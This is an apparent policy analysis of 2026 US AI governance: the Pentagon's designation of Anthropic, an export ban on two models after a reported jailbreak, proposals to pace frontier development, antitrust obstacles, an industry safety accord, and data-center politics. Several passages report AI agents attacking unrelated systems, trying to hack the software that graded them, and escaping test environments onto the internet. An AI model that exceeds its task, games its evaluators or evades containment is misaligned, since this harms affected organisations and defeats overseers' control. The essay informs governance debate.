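The administration had already used its power as a customer against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either, so the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier could set such limits.

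In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on March 3, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. One of the laws he used lets agencies exclude suppliers whose technology might compromise government systems. The Pentagon also issued a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic sued over both.

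The two cases ended differently. In August, Judge Lin, a federal judge in California, found the parallel designation illegal. She wrote that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered part of the contract.

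The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. In April, after the first rulings, MeriTalk noted that those contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. Neither designation stops Anthropic from training or releasing a model, although losing a large customer leaves it less money to do so.

The dispute also shows that action taken in the name of security does not always restrict AI further. Hegseth punished a developer for keeping limits on how the military could use its model. A company considering strict safety rules of its own now has to weigh the risk of losing government business.

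### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against hacking. The administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone by midnight.

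The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards. He said the method could make a "cyber weapon" work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the partner was Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

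Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, later told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Without a published evaluation, outsiders have no good way to tell who was right.

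Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It can send one without first proposing a rule for public comment, and Kessler said no review by other departments was required. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

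The second ground fits the letter poorly, because the regulation names particular countries while the letter covered every foreigner. It was also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. The law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, so it would probably apply if Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer a copy of Fable's weights. But a Canadian who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the weights.

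Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access might eventually give away much of the technology through distillation. A foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner a program in machine-readable form as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the original code. Commerce also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests many members thought the department lacked that power.

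An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court had little reason to settle the question.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he lifted the ban on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said that Commerce could bring back the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

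Other companies also came under pressure. On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners. De Mooy says the restricted period lasted two weeks. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the June order's process. Companies can still legally decline a review, but they have reason to fear that the government will respond with a letter.

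### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The reported request went further than the June letter because it concerned research rather than access to a finished model. But it was only a request, and the two companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of December 5.

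### What executive power can and cannot do

The June ban shows that an administration opposed to strict limits will still impose one when it sees an immediate threat. Lutnick's letter cut off access to a model for what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people in less than seven hours, without a congressional vote or court hearing. Opponents of a voluntary 90-day review had stopped it with only a few phone calls. Trump therefore objects less to slowing AI companies when the danger is specific and concerns national security than when the proposal is an industry-wide rule.

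Economic incentives help explain the difference. Stopping two models for a few weeks costs one company money and inconveniences its customers, and officials can reverse it as soon as investors get nervous. A licensing law would affect every frontier developer's investment plans for years. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted the ban to end quickly because a longer one could shake confidence in the US AI industry. But the ban may have ended simply because Anthropic made the changes officials wanted. Either way, nobody knows whether this administration would keep a restriction in place for a year while investors complained.

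Export law could support a broader rule. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a special category for newly controlled items to publish technical thresholds for AI models of concern. If the department then required a license for foreign access to any model above the thresholds, most developers would need government permission for a normal public release, which would be a form of licensing without a new statute. Every affected company would have a reason to sue, and the government would have to defend the doubtful claim that using a model is an export. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases, but he told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

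It would be harder to limit training with export controls. A company that trains a model in Texas for its own use exports nothing, however many chips it uses. The controls could slow companies that depend on foreign researchers by keeping those researchers away from the weights. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the people who would fix the safety problems, and could drive away the foreign talent the US lead depends on. The R Street Institute objects more generally that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that inspectors can track. A compute cap would still need a statute, or a very broad reading of the Defense Production Act.

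Officials also could not easily turn the reasoning behind the June ban into a general rule. If a model must be impossible to jailbreak, no current model qualifies, and Anthropic said that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". To write a workable rule, officials would have to decide how serious a jailbreak must be, who checks it, and how long the developer has to fix it. Acting case by case lets them avoid those decisions but exposes them to charges of favoritism. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and that Hegseth had celebrated the letter as proof that he was right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. OpenAI's restricted release shows that officials' concerns extended beyond Anthropic, though only Anthropic received a compulsory order.

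The ban also gave developers a reason to want a law. Anthropic's statement said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with protection against political favoritism, days before the letter arrived. Sacks and his allies opposed any formal power because they feared government overreach. That position was harder to defend after June, because the ban had shown that the government could restrict companies by letter even without a licensing law.

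## September to December 2026: company leaders ask to slow down and the president refuses

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, but Trump rejected the idea within two days. At the end of the month he and six executives signed a voluntary safety pledge, and in November Anthropic unilaterally postponed a training run.

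### What prompted the call

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models increasingly help to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He fears that this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

Evidence published later supports the claim about speed. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Even at 1.3 times, a year's progress would take about nine months.

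Amodei's other reason is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the subject of California's lawsuit. Without being asked to, the agents attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the software that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He describes this as a personal fear, and it depends heavily on how fast hacking skills improve.

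Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta had disclosed a similar incident. These failures happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late to prevent them.

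### What Amodei proposed

The essay sets out three steps, which Amodei says companies and governments could take in a different order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
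3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. The idea has a precedent, since bank supervisors already work inside some of the banks they oversee. Without such access, a company could promise to slow down and secretly carry on. The slowdown itself would come from the second and third steps.

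Amodei calls his proposal "pacing" and distinguishes it from a halt. A company could still train a model meant to surpass existing ones, but it would have to take enough time to make the model safe and let outsiders confirm that it is safe. The delay would depend on what the evaluators check and how often models fail. If every model passed at the first attempt, pacing would add very little time.

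He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about these dangers would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. Amodei believes that if companies had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

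Any company could leave a voluntary agreement to pace development, so it is not a strict limit. But if Congress required companies to get evaluators' approval before continuing training, pacing would become a form of licensing.

Altman and Musk gave their support even though both compete with Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. On September 29, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But the same day, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

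### The replies from Washington

On September 13 and 14, Trump replied that the United States was winning and that the only guardrail was a strong president. He also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" and invoked the "Golden Goose". David Sacks told companies that they could pace themselves voluntarily and did not need an antitrust waiver. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the responsibility lay with the companies.

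In his "Golden Goose" comment, Trump is repeating the argument that slowing AI would hurt economic growth. The argument has some force, since AI investment probably provided about a third of recent US growth. Pacing threatens less of that investment than a halt would, because companies could keep building data centers and selling access to their existing models. But it could still hurt growth. Investors are paying for next year's chips because they expect much better models, and a slowdown lasting years would give them reason to spend less.

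Trump's point about winning concerns China. He had given the same reason in May for canceling the signing of his order on model reviews. The argument is weak against a short slowdown but strong against a long one that China does not join. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before. The Americans would lose one month of their lead after two months, and all of it after a year. Amodei's answer to the problem of a long slowdown is international coordination, but Trump turned that down too, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

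In June, the Commerce Department got two Anthropic models shut off within hours, which gives some support to the claim that a strong president is guardrail enough. But officials used export controls, which would have been little use against the Hugging Face attack because it began inside a company's own testing program. A president also has to learn about a danger before he can act on it, and Trump had revoked the order that required companies to report their largest training runs and safety tests. And any protection that depends on one president's judgment ends when he leaves office.

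Johnson was right that the companies are responsible for what they build, and Amodei would agree. But competition discourages caution, because a company that spends three extra months on safety bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of lower risk. Making companies pay for the damage they cause would reduce this problem, which is an argument for strict liability laws. The White House had moved the other way in March, when it asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's misuse of their models.

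Trump's supporters were not the only people who suspected the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. If everyone slowed down at once, the company in front would probably stay there. Rivals' support for a slowdown does not remove the suspicion, because all the companies would save money if none had to hurry to build the next model.

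The companies' self-interest is a good reason not to let them write the rules, but weak grounds for dismissing the danger, since a company can profit from a true warning. Self-interest also doesn't explain parts of the plan well, because a firm that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to invite outsiders to inspect its training and report its mistakes.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

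Sacks was right that any company may slow down by itself. But rivals that agree to slow down together risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Suppose three developers each plan to begin training a new model in January. If one of them decides to wait until March, it has broken no law. The same is true if all three decide separately to wait, though a court might look for signs of a secret deal. But if their chief executives meet and agree to wait until March, the companies have jointly delayed competing products, and their customers can argue that they lost two months' use of a better model.

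Judges condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. An agreement to produce less is close to that category. Even if the developers persuaded a judge to weigh their agreement's benefits against its harms, the judge would mainly count benefits to competition.

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978. It reasoned that Congress had decided in favor of competition, and that people who thought competition was too dangerous in their industry had to take that argument to Congress.

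The government has also treated a slowdown in technology as an antitrust offense before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Their alleged agreement delayed equipment that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying something they consider dangerous. A judge might well want to take that difference into account, but the 1978 ruling leaves little room to do so.

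Even if a friendly administration promised not to prosecute, customers and state attorneys general could still sue, and successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. If customers proved that a two-month delay had cost them $2 billion, the developers would owe $6 billion.

Companies run little antitrust risk when they share safety research, develop common tests, or lobby for a law that would slow them all down. If Congress passed that law, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, so companies would not need an antitrust exemption. They need one mainly for the voluntary coordination that the administration says it prefers to regulation.

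An antitrust bill already existed in Congress when the argument began. To work, an exemption would have to protect companies from private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones, and specify which agreements it covered. A narrow version might cover only the timing of frontier training and the sharing of safety information, with officials present at every meeting. Agreements on prices, wages or the division of customers would still be prohibited.

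Congress has loosened antitrust rules for cooperation between companies before. Under a 1984 law that it later extended, companies that register a joint research project pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, and judges must weigh the project's benefits. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and companies that follow them have a defense against antitrust claims. The first Trump administration used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. To use it to slow AI development, officials would have to find that doing so served national defense, which is nearly the opposite of what Trump has argued.

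An antitrust exemption has critics on both the left and right. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative site The Patriot Post, includes a demand that companies "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended" so that they can form a cartel. The critics' concern is reasonable, because executives who meet to discuss when to train their next models will learn a lot about each other's products and might find it easier to coordinate on prices.

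Sacks's advice leaves each company free to pace itself, but each will worry that the others won't do the same. An agreement between them would address that worry, but the law may forbid one.

### The Accord of September 29

Two weeks after rejecting pacing, Trump invited the industry's leaders to the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as one page long and deliberately light. Mascellino counts two pages because he includes the signature page.

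Trump signed, along with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Brockman and Amodei came from opposite sides of the industry's political fight. Brockman had funded the super PAC that opposed state AI laws, and Amodei's company had funded its opponents.

The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits":

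1. Internal controls that monitor each model's capabilities and behavior during training and use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
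4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors, and also makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The wording about hacking is a direct response to the summer's incidents. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

The outside auditor is the most significant part. California had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing the bill, and the largest developers had now promised the president that they would be audited. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or hold back a model that fails. The Accord also covers access in much less detail than Amodei's essay, which called for evaluators who work inside a company and can examine its training methods. It omits his limits on the rate of progress,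 so the part of his plan that Trump accepted would not slow any company down.

He told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It created no new legal requirements, and it had no deadlines until December 3, more than two months after the signing. A company that ignores it may still face some legal risk. If the company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models when none does, a state attorney general could accuse it of deception, much as California has accused OpenAI of misleading the public. If a company includes the four layers in the safety plan that SB 53 requires it to publish, California can fine it for not following them. Both actions would rely on the kind of state law that the administration has been trying to override.

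Trump's signature leaves the antitrust question open. The Supreme Court decided in 1940 that companies cannot excuse an illegal agreement by showing that officials knew about it or encouraged it. Meetings about safety standards are probably lawful, but executives who used them to coordinate their training schedules would face the same antitrust risk as before he signed.

The companies and the president left an opening for legislation. "Over time," they wrote, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The language is weak and covers only the four layers, so it doesn't help a proposal for a compute cap. But a member of Congress who proposes making outside audits mandatory can now point out that Trump has signed a document calling them "critical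 to ensuring a safe future".

The signatories disagreed about how much they had accomplished. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job finished. Vice President Vance that day praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

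There is a reasonable case for the administration's approach. Trump got commitments from six rivals in little more than two weeks, while a law would have taken at least months. The companies can also revise their standards as models change, whereas Congress rarely updates technical rules. But four of the six companies (Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic) had made such promises before. In July 2023 they were among seven AI companies that gave Joe Biden voluntary commitments, which included outside testing of their models before release. Three of those four later disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments.

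### A new name for AI

Also on September 29, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is titled "President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence". Basu reports that Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law. The order does not change what developers may do, and it cannot change the wording of statutes that already define artificial intelligence.

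The government's new vocabulary could cause confusion, however. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost everything, and many supporters of strict limits want to ban only that. As the government uses the term, a "ban on super intelligence" would also cover chatbots and spam filters. Anyone drafting such a bill will have to define the term carefully, and opponents will find it easier to portray the bill as a ban on AI in general.

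### Amodei's second essay

On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose AI's benefits. But he now asks for binding federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general.

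The bill he describes would strictly limit AI development. He wants the government to have the power to block a release, or even a company's internal training and use of a model, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined process, a requirement that reflects Anthropic's experience in June. He also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

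Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also opposes any weakening of existing liability. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers Amodei's overall strategy inadequate. Anthropic tries to stay ahead so that it can set an example, and Mowshowitz thinks this pushes rivals to race toward more powerful AI as well as toward better safety.

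Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, criticizes the plan for relying too much on what the United States can do alone. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal, resuming only if China refused. He supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure can keep the decisions from being contested, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature.

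### What Anthropic's delay achieves

Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for Congress. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next.

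Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders might react differently to a year-long delay, but the rise suggests that a slowdown by a leading company need not frighten the market.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, which tracks how quickly AI systems improve, how much they speed up the researchers who build them, and how that speedup brings the next improvement sooner.

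Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that one of the forecast's main inputs is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They express the speedup as a multiple, subtract 1, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the remainder is 0.5. After one doubling it is 1, so they work twice as fast, and after two doublings it is 2, so they work three times as fast. The forecasters extend this trend until AI can replace the engineers altogether. They can judge a policy by comparing when AI reaches such milestones with and without it. Because the inputs are uncertain, they get a wide range of possible delays and report the median.

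The delay is so short because research continues while pretraining waits. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and improve their methods with the models they already have. When the new run begins in January, it will benefit from six weeks of better methods. What the company loses is the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. A simplified calculation gives a sense of the size:

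days of progress lost ≈ days of delay × extra research speed from the new model.

If the new model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days sets research back about 2.5 days. Lifland thinks the group's figure is slightly too low, but even a figure several times as high would mean a delay of less than three weeks.

Waiting periods do more because companies would have to observe one for each new model, and the lost time accumulates. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same computer model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of the word. These are the median estimates:

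| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60-day wait, or 60 to 90 days | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) | Gould and Bostock |

For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even then, the delay is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. As with the training delay, Gould and Bostock's explanation is that researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

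These results depend on one group's assumptions, and the group has changed its forecasts quickly. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all human AI researchers before 2029. By November all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If AI speeds up research less than they expect, dangerous capabilities will arrive later, and a missing model will set progress back even less.

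The estimate also covers only part of what Anthropic might gain. The company has six more weeks to improve its security and safety methods before it begins training a more powerful model, all of which it can use even if the world's most dangerous AI arrives only three days later than it otherwise would. Lifland also sees some value in practicing a waiting period, because a company that has tried one can tell legislators what burdens it imposes, which can help them write a better rule.

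But one company's delay does not slow its rivals. If OpenAI or Google trains a similarly strong model on schedule, Anthropic's restraint may change only which company has one first. The voluntary pacing that Sacks recommended is legal and requires little of the government, but on these estimates it would delay progress by only a few days or weeks unless the other developers join in. The longer delays in the table would require a law or an agreement among competitors. If the forecasters are right that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2027, a two-month delay would move that only to the end of February 2028, while Trump is still president.

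## Opposition to data centers and the November 2026 elections

Several towns had voted to restrict data centers before company leaders proposed slowing AI down in September 2026. On November 3, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The same day, Democrats who had promised to restrict data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, and their party won both chambers of Congress.

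These restrictions could delay a large share of planned construction, but they are a weak limit on frontier AI because developers can build elsewhere and reserve existing capacity for training. Much of the opposition is also about power bills, which Congress could address without regulating AI models.

### How the opposition grew

Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists the main complaints: higher power bills, damage to land, polluted air and water, and noise that is unbearable in some areas. Residents also dislike secretive deals between local officials and developers and want to hold companies to their promises of jobs. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, found concerns about energy bills, land use and local control across ten states. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers,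 Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that Black environmental organizers have been waging some of these fights for years.

Most of these complaints would apply equally to a steel mill. A quiet data center with its own clean power supply would address several of them, whatever models the company trained there.

Electricity bills made data centers a campaign issue. Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in November 2025 after arguing that data centers should "pay their fair share" for power, according to GZERO Media. Fortune (2025) suggested that the issue had resonated in that month's elections, but it had no exit polls to confirm this.

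In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure to require voter approval of large tax increment financing districts, which let a city spend future property taxes on a development. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls it the first ballot measure of its kind. In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban on data centers in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles (Baustin, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, 2026).

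State officials were more divided. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures. Three places in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums in November.

New York paused construction of AI data centers in July. *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings* (Bennett, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the pause "backwards" and that John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, warned that "China wins". Fetterman's warning is a weak argument against a pause in one state, because a company that cannot build in New York can build in Ohio, but it is a stronger argument against a national moratorium.

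Politicians who had welcomed data centers began to retreat. According to Brookings, Texas Governor Greg Abbott endorsed an "audit" of data center development, and Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, signed an order imposing new rules on their approval. Shapiro's Republican opponent had accused him of being too favorable to tech firms. Brookings also cites a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, which found that both parties had turned against data centers and that Republicans' posts were more negative.

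### The federal moratorium bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 in the Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House), which would pause new data centers while Congress works on rules for AI. A Washington Examiner article reposted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page describes the bill and its later supporters.

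In June, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national data center moratorium. *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026) described him as one of the highest-ranking lawmakers to do so. A week later, the committee was preparing to vote on data center energy legislation, but a moratorium was "not on the table", according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026).

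Prompted by the midterms, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on November 11, and he urged his colleagues to act before they lost their majority. His spokesperson said the moratorium should last until Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise people's rates.

Sanders and Hawley therefore want the same pause but would end it on different terms. If Congress passed a guarantee on power bills next spring, Hawley would no longer have a reason for a moratorium, but Sanders would still be waiting for rules on AI itself. A bill that both men could support would have to specify which condition ended the ban. Hawley's condition, which has nothing to do with frontier models, is easier to meet.

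The wider alliance between left and right has the same weakness. Sanders and Steve Bannon had both wanted something stronger than the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order. In September Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said Washington needed to play "a much bigger role" in AI, but he ruled out a moratorium. The Blaze's *Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard*, a warning from the right, criticized Republican leaders for staying quiet about rising bills and lost land while Trump championed the industry. These critics all distrust the technology companies, but they have not agreed on a measure that senators could vote for.

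### Who should pay for the power

The administration and House Republicans mostly responded to complaints about electricity bills and did not try to limit construction. In March several of the largest technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centers need. The pledge was voluntary, and state regulators still decide how utilities divide most of these costs among customers.

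Congress took up the same question in the Ratepayer Protection Act, introduced in June by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, explains how it works. The bill covers new electricity agreements for computing sites with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts. State regulators and some utilities would have to consider a standard under which these customers:

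- pay the full extra cost of the infrastructure that serves them,
- cover whatever cost remains if they cancel, and
- post financial guarantees before the utility starts building.

Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines and a substation for a data center, and the developer abandons the project after paying $100 million. If the utility recovers the rest from 500,000 other customers, each pays $400 for equipment they did not need. Under the standard, the developer's guarantee would cover the remaining $200 million.

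But the bill only requires regulators to consider the standard, and they could reject it. They would have a year to open proceedings or set a hearing date, and two years to reach a decision. A utility would be exempt if its state had already held a similar proceeding, whatever the outcome. Saunders suspects that this exemption would cover many of the utilities with the most data centers. He still sees some value in the bill, because regulators who rejected the standard would have to give reasons in writing, and residents could challenge the utility's figures.

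The committee approved the bill 52 to 0, and House leaders scheduled a floor vote for the week of September 14 under a procedure that requires two-thirds support. Speaker Johnson had just left AI safety to the companies, so Republican leaders were willing to legislate on who pays for substations but not to restrict which AI models companies may train.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already proposed a stricter bill, the GRID Act, in February 2026. It would require data centers to have their own power source and disclose their current and expected electricity use. In September, Hawley introduced a bill to stop tech companies from receiving special tax breaks when they build in low-income communities. In November he was still demanding a guarantee against rate increases, so neither the companies' pledge nor the House bill had settled the issue.

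Fixing the problem of power bills would probably help the industry, because it would remove the most widely felt reason for a ban, and companies that train frontier models can afford to pay for a substation.

### What the polls measured

Pollsters in 2025 and 2026 asked three different questions: whether people wanted a data center nearby, whether they wanted AI to slow down or stay under control, and whether either issue affected their vote.

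| Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poll cited by Fortune, September 2025 | Americans | 44% would welcome a data center nearby |
| Gallup, reported August 2026 | Americans | 71% oppose building AI data centers in their local area |
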